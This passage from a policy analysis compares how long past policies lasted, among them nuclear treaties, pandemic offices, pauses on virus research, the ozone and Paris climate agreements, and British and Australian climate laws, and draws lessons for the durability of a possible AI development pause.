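All three treaties, like most nuclear treaties since the 1960s, allowed either side to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The clause requires a president to give a reason for leaving, but the departing government decides for itself whether that reason is good enough.

Finke surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none has criteria for deciding when its purpose has been fulfilled. Some have an end date and others run indefinitely, and most of their exit rules cover states that want to leave early. Without agreed criteria, a government can declare a treaty obsolete, much as Bush did with the ABM Treaty. A pause on AI would be especially vulnerable, because its supporters and opponents would disagree from the start about when AI had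 become safe enough.

Exit clauses can slow a departure in two ways. A notice period makes a state wait between announcing its exit and leaving. A waiting period bars it from giving notice during the treaty's first years. In Finke's survey, notice periods range from three months in New START to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, with six months in New START's predecessor, START. The two-year period did little to hinder Japan, which gave notice in 1934 and was free of the naval limits at the end of 1936.

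The best-known data come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), a study of 86 international agreements. It found longer notice periods where each state could gain by cheating while the others complied. Koremenos later found longer waiting periods where governments face "commitment problems", according to the notes to Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019). A commitment problem arises when a government may later want to abandon what it now promises, for example after an election. An agreement to limit AI would have both problems, so on this evidence it should have a long notice period and a long waiting period. The four months that Finke recommends looks short by that standard.

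A notice period can also give voters time to change the decision, because a state may cancel its notice before it takes effect. The Gambia gave a year's notice in November 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. An election happened to fall three weeks later, voters removed the president, and his successor cancelled the notice in February. If an American president serving a single four-year term gave notice at a random moment, six months' notice would run past the next inauguration one time in eight, and twelve months' notice one time in four. A president can lower those odds by acting early, as Bush did eleven months into his first term.

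A waiting period is more reliable while it lasts. The Paris climate agreement required a three-year wait and then one year's notice, which delayed Trump's first withdrawal until the day after the 2020 election (Huikuri, 2023). But a waiting period runs only once, so a treaty that has been in force for ten years no longer has this protection against the next president.

Domestic law can also make it harder for a government to leave a treaty. Helfer counts 39 countries whose constitutions require the legislature's approval to leave at least some treaties. South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court in 2016 without asking parliament, and a court made it revoke its notice of withdrawal.

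### The price of an easy exit

A strict exit clause might deter states from signing. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI is, or whether its rivals will comply, takes a smaller risk if it can leave quickly. Finke argues for four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If the notice period were longer, a country outside the agreement could catch up before members were free to respond. A member that cannot leave in time may cheat instead, which is worse for the others than an open withdrawal.

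A short notice period also makes other states' promises less valuable. If the United States can leave in four months, China has to plan for an American exit after every presidential election, and may keep a secret project ready. Koremenos argues in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that treaties include details such as the notice period to prevent opportunistic exits of this kind. A state choosing between two drafts therefore has to weigh its own freedom to leave against its rivals' freedom to do the same.

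Some evidence suggests that states care more about their rivals leaving a treaty than about their own freedom to leave. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) collected the exit clauses of 619 environmental treaties. About a third required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less, and most of the rest gave no notice period. States were more likely to sign treaties that required more than twelve months. They also preferred clauses like those in treaties they had already signed, perhaps because the same legal advisers worked on both.

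This result counts against the idea that easy exit attracts signatories, but it rests on very few treaties. Only about 2% of the 619, or roughly a dozen, required more than twelve months' notice. States may also accept a long notice period in a fisheries treaty because little is at stake. None of the three nuclear treaties in the table required more than six months' notice, and the Senate approved each of them by a wide margin.

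## Pandemic preparedness offices and pauses on risky virus research

Unlike the nuclear testing halt, which has large laboratories and billions of dollars a year behind it, CAISI has a small staff that watches for a disaster that may never come. Its closest American precedent is a White House team that watched for pandemics and had at most about twenty people. Presidents of both parties have built that team up after outbreaks, and it has shrunk or vanished in between. Over the same years, the government paused research that could make viruses more dangerous, lifted the pause, and then imposed a broader one.

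### The global health security directorate

After Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, Barack Obama's staff set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence inside the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Bill Clinton's White House had earlier created a health security post in 1998. George W. Bush dropped it in 2001 but brought it back after the anthrax letters that autumn.

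In May 2018 John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser, merged the directorate with units for arms control and weapons of mass destruction. Its head, Timothy Ziemer, left and nobody replaced him, though some of his staff moved to the merged unit. Joe Biden restored a separate directorate on his first day in office in January 2021. No law protected the directorate, so neither change needed a vote.

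Former officials disagree about whether the merger harmed the response to Covid-19. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, argued in the Washington Post in March 2020 that closing it had left the White House without a senior official whose main job was to spot an outbreak and push the agencies to act. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged unit, replied in the same newspaper a few days later. He wrote that the biodefence staff had kept working, that combining related specialists had made the unit stronger, and that the NSC had grown too large under Obama. Bolton also defended the merger, citing the team's work on an Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2018 and 2019.

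The two accounts are mostly consistent on the facts. The staff kept working, but they lost a leader with direct access to the top of the White House. The effect of that loss is harder to judge. Even after the merger, officials warned Trump about the virus in January 2020. One of the worst early delays came from a faulty test that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to laboratories in February. A senior health official in the White House might have noticed the problem sooner and pressed for another test, but could not have made the president take the warnings seriously.

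Obama's staff had also left written instructions for such an outbreak. According to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*, Trump's officials received a briefing on this "pandemic playbook" in his first year and then forgot about it. The merger probably did some harm, but less than Cameron's account implies.

### An office that Congress created

In December 2022 Congress tried to make the arrangement permanent by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) within the Executive Office of the President, as part of a large spending law. The law made the office's director the president's principal adviser on pandemics, responsible for coordinating the agencies' preparations and responses. It also required regular reports to Congress on how well prepared the country was. But it set no minimum number of staff and no penalty for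 leaving the director's post vacant.

Even Biden, who signed the law, did not open the office until the summer of 2023. Its first director, the retired general Paul Friedrichs, also ran the NSC directorate, according to HSToday. The office took over the work of the White House teams on Covid-19 and mpox, and later coordinated the response to bird flu. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* says the office's staff peaked at 15 in 2024. Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* gives a figure of about 20.

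The Biden staff left after Trump returned in January 2025, and by the middle of that year the office was empty. Reports differ on whether Trump ever appointed a director. NOTUS describes Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, as his choice for the job. Think Global Health reports that the appointment never went through and that Parker ran the NSC's biosecurity unit instead. Parker resigned in July 2025, which left that unit empty too.

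The office stayed empty for about a year, during which the country had a record measles outbreak. In early July 2026, during a very large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the White House brought in Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead the office. She is on loan from the health department. The NSC also reappointed Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Former officials told NOTUS that both women were well qualified but needed a full staff.

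The White House says the work continues elsewhere. A spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC and two other White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together with the agencies. Some evidence supports this. KFF, a health policy research group, found in *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) that the government had released money for the current Ebola outbreak at least as fast as in earlier ones. But KFF also found that the government had restructured its response so heavily, including by eliminating its foreign aid agency, that nobody yet knows the consequences. Paying for the response to an outbreak is also easier than preparing for one that has not started. In September the Atlantic Council was still urging Trump to restore the White House's capacity, in *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026).

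The statute preserved the office but did not keep it staffed. The directorate, which had no statute, fared better under Trump in 2018 than the office did in 2025, because some of its staff stayed on in the merged unit. The law did give Brenner an existing title and set of duties, but Biden had recreated the directorate in a day without one.

Part of the trouble is that no company or agency has to stop work when OPPR is unstaffed, because none needs its permission for anything. Reactor builders, by contrast, need a licence from the NRC. The people who would benefit from OPPR's work also don't know who they are until an outbreak reaches them. A law that formally established CAISI would have the same weakness unless developers or agencies had to wait for its test results.

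### The first pause and the review that replaced it

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Scientists do it to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic and to help design vaccines. But an altered virus could escape from the laboratory, or someone could misuse the published method.

The argument became public in 2012, after two research groups had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts that flu researchers then stopped such work for a year. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. A National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014),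 cites a recent series of safety incidents at government laboratories. Officials also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was funding it, Newsday reported. About 20 projects stopped, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them.

Critics doubt that the pause covered the right experiments. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials have said that this work did not meet the definition, because nobody had shown that those bat viruses could infect people. Whether the pause applied to an experiment could therefore depend on who interpreted the definition.

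The pause outlasted Obama's presidency by eleven months. Obama's White House published guidance for a replacement days before he left office, and Trump's health department adopted it in December 2017. Under the new rules, a panel would weigh the risks and benefits of each proposed experiment before the department paid for it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the rules a reasonable set of principles but said the review process needed strengthening. According to Reason, the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

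### A broader pause

Covid-19 revived the issue, because some people suspected that the virus had come from the Wuhan laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced tighter rules. They replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and also covered threats to crops and livestock, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). They were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Agencies and universities had a year to prepare, and a presidential election fell within that year. On May 5, 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, Trump signed an order to replace them. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) write that the government introduced the policy "and then quickly rescinded"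 it.

Trump's Executive Order 14292 was stricter than Biden's policy. It ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and certain other countries, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. In June, the Washington Examiner reported in *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* that scientists had 13 days to tell NIH about any of their work that met the new definition.

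NIH suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. The group also reported that NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and drugs can usually cure it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

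The order set deadlines of 90 to 180 days for new guidelines, but the replacement policy took 441 days. A former official blamed the delay on constant turnover among the White House staff who handle these issues. NOTUS adds that OPPR had helped finish similar policies under Biden, so emptying the office may have slowed a policy Trump himself wanted.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for experiments that could cause serious harm to society and have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment only might fall under the ban, an outside board has about 90 days to make a recommendation. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding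 for up to five years.

Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told *Science* that it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the government should pay for safer laboratories instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

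NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, which were due on November 17. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still showed the projects as paused and included no NIH guidance.

| Step | President | What it did | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
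| October 2014 pause | Obama | Stopped new funding for some work on flu, SARS and MERS | About 20, with roughly half later exempted |
| December 2017 review | Trump | Let a panel judge experiments one by one | A handful reviewed, nearly all allowed |
| May 2024 policy | Biden | Extended review to more pathogens from May 2025 | No count known |
| May 2025 order | Trump | Ended some foreign funding and suspended other projects | More than 40 suspended; 172 more flagged |
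| July 2026 policy | Trump | Banned funding for seven kinds of result | Flagged projects still on hold in November |

### Does a pause that returns count as durable?

Pausing risky virus research seems to have some support from both parties. A Democratic president began the first pause, and the Republican president whose officials lifted it in 2017 later imposed a second one himself. Each of the last three presidents has ended up with some form of control over these experiments. An AI pause that lapsed might likewise come back, even under the party that had ended it.

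But a durable policy has to keep working, and a pause was in force for only about 57 of the 146 months between October 2014 and December 2026, or 39% of the time. For more than seven years between pauses, a laboratory could get federal money for the kind of experiment that the 2014 pause had stopped, if a panel approved it or never saw it. A new pause cannot erase a method that scientists published during the gap. Similarly, a renewed pause on AI development could not remove a model that a company had already released.

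The reasons for the second pause were also different, which changed what it covered. The 2014 pause followed accidents in American laboratories and named three kinds of virus. The 2025 order grew out of suspicion of the Wuhan laboratory and the officials who had funded it, so it restricted foreign research most. Its definition was also broad enough to include tuberculosis research. If an AI pause were revived because voters were angry about lost jobs, it might cover office software and miss a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

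The idea that someone should check these experiments before the government pays for them has lasted better. Such checks are worth having, but the 2017 panel shows that they can amount to little. The controls also apply mainly to federally funded research. According to the July policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, would take a statute.

Rand Paul, a Republican senator, has tried several times to write such checks into law. His *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which reached the full Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to review risky projects before they receive federal money. A later president could leave that board as empty as OPPR, but if agencies could not fund the research without the board's approval, an empty board would block the funding. Scientists would then have a reason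 to demand that the president fill the seats, which nobody with comparable influence had when OPPR was empty. The current suspension already blocks research in this way, since it continues until the new review system is ready, and every missed deadline has made it longer.

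## Ozone and climate commitments

The United States has adopted and dropped controls on virus research depending on the views of whoever was in office. It has done the same with the Paris climate agreement, which it has joined twice and left twice since 2016. But it has stayed in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, through six changes of the president's party. Domestic climate laws have also differed in how long they last. Britain's has been in force for eighteen years, while Australia repealed its carbon price after two.

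### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. High in the atmosphere they destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol gave every member a schedule for reducing CFCs. Rich countries had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries got ten extra years.

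Panels of scientists and engineers regularly review the evidence, and members can act on it without writing a new treaty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment tightens the schedule for a chemical already listed and binds every member automatically, while adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. In 1990 and 1992, members used adjustments to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a full phase-out by 1996, and the US Senate did not have to vote again. An AI treaty would need a similar process to keep its limit on computing power up to date, but senators might hesitate to let other countries tighten a limit on American companies.

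The protocol also made staying out expensive. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that had not joined, so each new member shrank the market open to non-members. Members can also punish other members for breaking the rules. They first suspended a member's trading rights in November 2025, after North Korea kept exceeding its limits on HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

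China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund that pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The United States has provided roughly a quarter of that money, according to *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025).

Producers had less to lose than they first claimed. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but CFCs brought in only around 2% of its revenue. The company had looked for substitutes in the 1970s and stopped when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Once every competitor faced the same limits, DuPont could expect to sell a newer and more expensive chemical.

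Cheating is fairly easy to detect because the gases mix into the air, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. Between 2013 and 2019, monitoring stations picked up unreported emissions of a banned CFC. Scientists traced much of the gas to eastern China, and emissions fell after a Chinese crackdown. The stations have since detected higher emissions of another gas, HFC-23, than countries report, and members have not yet explained the gap.

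The protocol has worked as intended. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the protocol's members, says they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

### The Senate votes and the Trump administration

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0, although Ronald Reagan's officials had disagreed about it. Newspapers reported in 1987 that his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty. Reagan sided with the negotiators and called the result "a model of cooperation".

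Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to cover them. A group of Republicans asked Donald Trump to send the amendment to the Senate during his first term, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Congress still passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020, as part of a large spending bill that Trump signed. The act reduces American production and imports of HFCs in steps, reaching an 85% cut in 2036.

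Joe Biden then submitted the amendment, and the Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour, including their leader, Mitch McConnell (Friedman and Davenport, 2022, *Senate Ratifies Pact to Curb Broad Category of Potent Greenhouse Gases*). Without them the amendment would have had 48 votes, 16 short of the two thirds it needed.

Business lobbying helped win those Republicans over. The US Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote yes and warned that it might count the vote in its annual ratings of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment, Joining 137 Nations*. An industry study had forecast 33,000 extra manufacturing jobs by 2027. American companies owned patents on the next generation of coolants. Under the amendment, members will stop trading HFCs with non-members from 2033.

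Trump's second administration has stayed in the protocol but tried to spend less on it. In 2025 it asked Congress to take back money meant for the protocol's fund, but that November the United States took a seat on the fund's executive committee. Experts estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.3 billion and $1.8 billion for 2027 to 2029. During budget talks in July 2026, US delegates called the experts' cost scenarios "maximalist", and Canada, Japan and the European Union also wanted more realistic figures. In November members settled on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. New contributions will be about a quarter lower than in the previous three years.

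In May 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency relaxed deadlines for supermarkets, air conditioning and chip factories to stop using certain HFCs. *Petition for Review* (2026), filed by the environmental group NRDC, challenges the change in court. But EPA (2026) acknowledged that its duties under the AIM Act "must be met unless and until Congress amends federal law". The agency can let a supermarket keep its old type of freezer for longer, but it cannot raise the national cap on HFCs, which drops again in 2029. Because Congress set the cap, the most important number, in the statute and left the details to the agency, a hostile administration could change only the details.

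### In and out of Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires much less of its members. Each government chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Governments must submit a target but have no legal duty to meet it. The agreement has no trade restrictions or penalties.

American negotiators wanted the Paris Agreement's emissions targets to be non-binding because they did not expect to get 67 votes in the Senate. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year, but the Senate never voted on it. Hours before the Paris conference ended in 2015, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, and they had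 the word changed to "should".

Barack Obama could then argue that the Paris Agreement created no new binding duties that needed the Senate's consent, and that it elaborated on its parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The Senate approved the UNFCCC by 92 to 0 in 1992, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026). Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive action, and his successors could leave or rejoin in the same way.

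| Step | President | Notice given | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Paris | Obama | September 3, 2016 | November 4, 2016 |
| Left Paris | Trump | November 4, 2019 | November 4, 2020 |
| Rejoined Paris | Biden | January 20, 2021 | February 19, 2021 |
| Left Paris again | Trump | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |
| Leaving the UNFCCC | Trump | February 27, 2026 | February 27, 2027 |

The Paris Agreement's waiting period slowed Trump's first exit but had expired by his second. In the ten years since it first joined, the United States has formally been a member 89% of the time, but a member under a president who supported the agreement only 41% of the time. For the rest of its membership it was mostly waiting to leave, and by 2025 it had stopped reporting its emissions.

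The exit from the UNFCCC may do more lasting damage, because only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, told Carbon Brief that there is a "very strong case" that a future president could rejoin on the basis of the Senate's 1992 vote. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks a new Senate vote would be necessary and therefore sees no way back for now. No court has ruled on the question. If Depledge is right, a later president would need the votes of 67 senators to reverse a withdrawal that one president made alone.

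Other countries did not follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Nicaragua and Syria, the last two countries outside the agreement, joined within months of Trump's first announcement in 2017. According to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*, the United States was still the only country to have left after its second exit, and 194 members remained. Depledge thinks an American exit would have been a serious threat ten years ago but is not one now.

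Staying in a climate agreement is easy, however, when each government picks its own target. Countries have been less consistent about commitments that cost them money. Eckstein (2026) reports in *Multilateral climate funds* that large donors are cutting climate finance and that Germany missed its €6 billion commitment in 2025. Countries have also come under pressure from the United States, which in 2025 threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against those that supported a plan to cut shipping emissions. Governments then postponed the plan.

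The other members' decision to stay in the Paris Agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether countries would stay in an AI treaty. If the United States left the agreement and burned more coal, other countries would suffer a little more warming, but if it left a pause on AI, it would pull ahead of them in a technology that might decide which country is the stronger military power.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

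Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is the clearest test of how long agreement between parties can protect a policy, because a British act has almost no other protection. Gordon Brown's Labour government introduced the bill after David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, had campaigned for one. Cameron had visited the Arctic and posed with huskies to show that his party had changed, according to the Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025). The Commons passed the bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

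The original act required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. A target that distant would have been easy to ignore, so the act also requires carbon budgets, which are five-year caps on total emissions. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years before it begins. In 2021 they set the budget for 2033 to 2037, with at least two general elections to come before it started.

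The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the size of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ward, of the London School of Economics, points out that the committee only advises, although critics sometimes say it dictates policy. Ministers may reject its advice if they publish their reasons. The government's plans for meeting the budgets can also be challenged in court. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled Conservative ministers' plans unlawful, and the government had to write new ones.

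In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero, which requires Britain to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. Because the act lets ministers change the target by order, the change passed after a short debate, without a recorded vote. The act has also survived changes of governing party in 2010 and 2024, Brexit and a pandemic. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, helped by the recession after 2008, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as power stations switched from coal to gas.

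Governments weakened the policies meant to deliver the budgets. David Cameron ended subsidies for onshore wind farms and dropped a rule on zero-carbon homes. Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035. Neither changed the act itself, so the committee still reported each year on how far policy fell short of the budgets, which made the weakening easier to see.

On October 2, 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election, which is due by August 2029. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the act forces ministers into policies that raise bills and drive industry abroad while world emissions keep rising, and promises a strategy for cheap energy instead. Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash* reports that Theresa May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" that ended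 "17 years of consensus". Murray's *'A terrible decision for business'* reports that business groups also objected, because companies had invested on the assumption that the targets would stay.

Badenoch's objection about costs has some merit. Some Conservatives cite a net cost of £319 billion over 15 years, apparently calculated from the committee's own figures. That is about £21 billion a year, or roughly £750 per household. The committee expects much of the spending to come early and the fuel savings later, which is awkward for any government that faces an election in between. Badenoch was also losing supporters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that led national polls at the time and had already promised to scrap net zero.

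Seventeen years of agreement is still a good result, and longer than the eleven years that the deal in *AI 2040* has to last. But the British consensus held while most of the costs were small or hidden in energy bills, whereas an AI pause would require companies and investors to give up large profits from the first day.

### Australia's carbon price

Australia shows how quickly such a consensus can disappear. Both main parties promised a system of tradable carbon permits before the 2007 election. In December 2009 Tony Abbott challenged Malcolm Turnbull, the leader of the conservative Liberal Party, over his support for the scheme and beat him by 42 votes to 41. After that the Liberals consistently opposed carbon pricing.

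Julia Gillard, Australia's Labor prime minister, made the carbon price easier for its opponents to attack. Days before the August 2010 election, she said there would be no carbon tax under her government. She then needed the Greens' support to stay in office, and a carbon price was part of their deal. The bill passed the lower house in October 2011 by 74 votes to 72. From July 2012, several hundred large polluters paid A$23 for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emitted.

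The Treasury expected the price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week, and the government gave back an average of A$10.10 through tax cuts and higher benefits. Abbott promised to abolish the price but keep most of the compensation, so millions of people who might otherwise have had a reason to defend the policy had little to lose by supporting him. He won the September 2013 election, and Parliament repealed the price in July 2014, as soon as a new Senate had taken its seats.

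The same Senate refused to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that Gillard's government had set up to lend to renewable energy projects. The bank was earning a return, and its borrowers wanted it to continue. The original carbon price was never restored, but in 2023 a later Labor government brought back a limited one by tightening emission limits that Abbott's government had created for big industrial sites.

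### Why ozone policy lasted longer

Visible harm is a popular explanation, but it fits neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Kigali Amendment well. People could picture a hole in the sky, and they feared skin cancer more than a warmer average temperature. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The Kigali Amendment is even harder to explain this way, because HFCs do their damage by warming the climate, as invisibly as carbon dioxide does, yet 21 Republican senators voted to limit them.

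Cost fits the pattern better. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that the United States supported Montreal and rejected Kyoto because it expected to gain from one and lose from the other. He used estimates that Montreal would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, while Kyoto would cost it $325 billion and bring it $12 billion. The Kyoto figures counted only benefits to Americans and depended heavily on how economists valued distant damage, so they probably understate the case for acting, but politicians at the time had similar figures.

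The Montreal Protocol's costs were low largely because of substitutes, which existed partly because of the treaty. DuPont had stopped looking for them and resumed only when it expected regulation. Governments can therefore limit something before a cheap replacement exists, but they need companies that believe they can make one. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, whose borrowers had a similar stake in it, outlived the carbon price.

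The number of companies in an industry matters less than what they can sell once it is regulated. A couple of dozen firms made nearly all the world's CFCs, which helped negotiators reach agreement because a few executives could speak for the industry. Australia's mining and power companies were also large and well organised, and they used that strength to oppose the carbon price. AI development is at least as concentrated as CFC production was, but CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while frontier models are most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

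Party identity explains some reversals on climate policy that cost cannot. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries became far cheaper between 2008 and 2025, so on cost alone British Conservatives should have found the Climate Change Act easier to support. Australia's coal industry was no more important in December 2009 than in 2007, when the Liberals promised a carbon price. In both countries a party leader saw an advantage in opposing a policy the party had once backed. No leader has yet tried this with the Montreal Protocol, perhaps because the companies that sell coolants give to Republicans and would object.

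These explanations overlap, and a handful of cases is too few to separate them fully. The Kigali vote is the most useful case because the country, the decade, the kind of harm and the parties' general positions on climate were the same as for Paris, but American manufacturers expected to profit from Kigali. That was enough to win over 21 of the 48 Republicans who voted. The other 27 voted no, whereas nobody voted no in 1988.

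## What the lasting policies had in common

Across the eight cases, a policy usually kept working if it continued without a new government decision and if someone with influence stood to lose when it stopped. Makers of new coolants profited from the ozone treaty, but the halt to nuclear testing has also lasted, even though no company sells anything because of it. Legal form and votes from both parties helped, though less than one might expect.

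Several cases have more than one row below because their policies had different outcomes. The fourth column shows how many times the governing party has changed since the policy was adopted.

| Policy | Instrument | Support at adoption | Changes | Formal outcome | Practical outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | One party | 1 | Revoked | Reporting ended | One signature could end it |
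| US AI testing institute | Agency decision | One party, with willing companies | 1 | Renamed | Still tests, but outsiders now see little of the results | Useful to the next government |
| AI chip export controls | Agency rules under a 2018 statute | Both parties | 2 | In force | Limits repeatedly loosened and tightened | Rivalry with China; presidential discretion |
| State and EU AI laws | State statutes; EU regulation | Broad in New York and Illinois | 0 in the states | Enacted; part of the EU act postponed | Too early to tell | Untested |
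| Federal AI safety bills | Proposed statutes | Sponsors from both parties | – | Not enacted | None | No agreement on method |
| Reactor licensing | Statute | Split House vote, but not over licensing | 10 | In force | Works, with less independence | No licence, no reactor |
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | Both parties | 4 | US withdrew after 30 years | Limits ended | Strategy changed |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | One party | 1 | US left | Limits collapsed | Needed repeated waivers from an opponent |
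| Halt to US nuclear tests | Law until 1998, then presidential policy | Congress, with a reluctant president | 6 | Still policy | No tests | Laboratories found a substitute |
| White House pandemic office | Statute | Part of a large spending law | 1 | In force | Empty for about a year | Nobody needed its decisions |
| Virus research pauses | Limits on federal funding | Presidents of both parties | 3 | Lifted, then reimposed | In force 39% of the time | Each administration's own view |
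| Montreal Protocol | Treaty | Both parties (83–0) | 6 | In force | Nearly all the gases phased out | Makers could sell substitutes |
| Paris Agreement | Executive action | One party | 3 | US left twice | No steady American effort | One president could leave |
| Britain's Climate Change Act | Statute | Both parties (463–3) | 2 | In force, but under threat | Emissions about half their 1990 level | Agreement while costs were small |
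| Australia's carbon price | Statute | One side (74–72) | 1 | Repealed after two years | Ended | Opposition campaigned on repeal |

### Policies that create their own supporters

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a policy changes the politics around it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) gives examples of lobbies that formed because of an existing policy. For instance, after Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand better ones.

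People also make plans that depend on a policy, which can make it hard to reverse. American workers pay for the pensions of people who have already retired. If the country switched to private savings, one generation would have to pay twice, for its parents' retirement and for its own. Ronald Reagan could not solve that problem. Margaret Thatcher faced much less of it, because Labour and Conservative governments had alternated through the 1960s and 1970s and Britain never developed a mature earnings-related scheme. Changes of government can therefore keep a policy from acquiring defenders, which is a bad sign for any AI rule adopted in the next few years.

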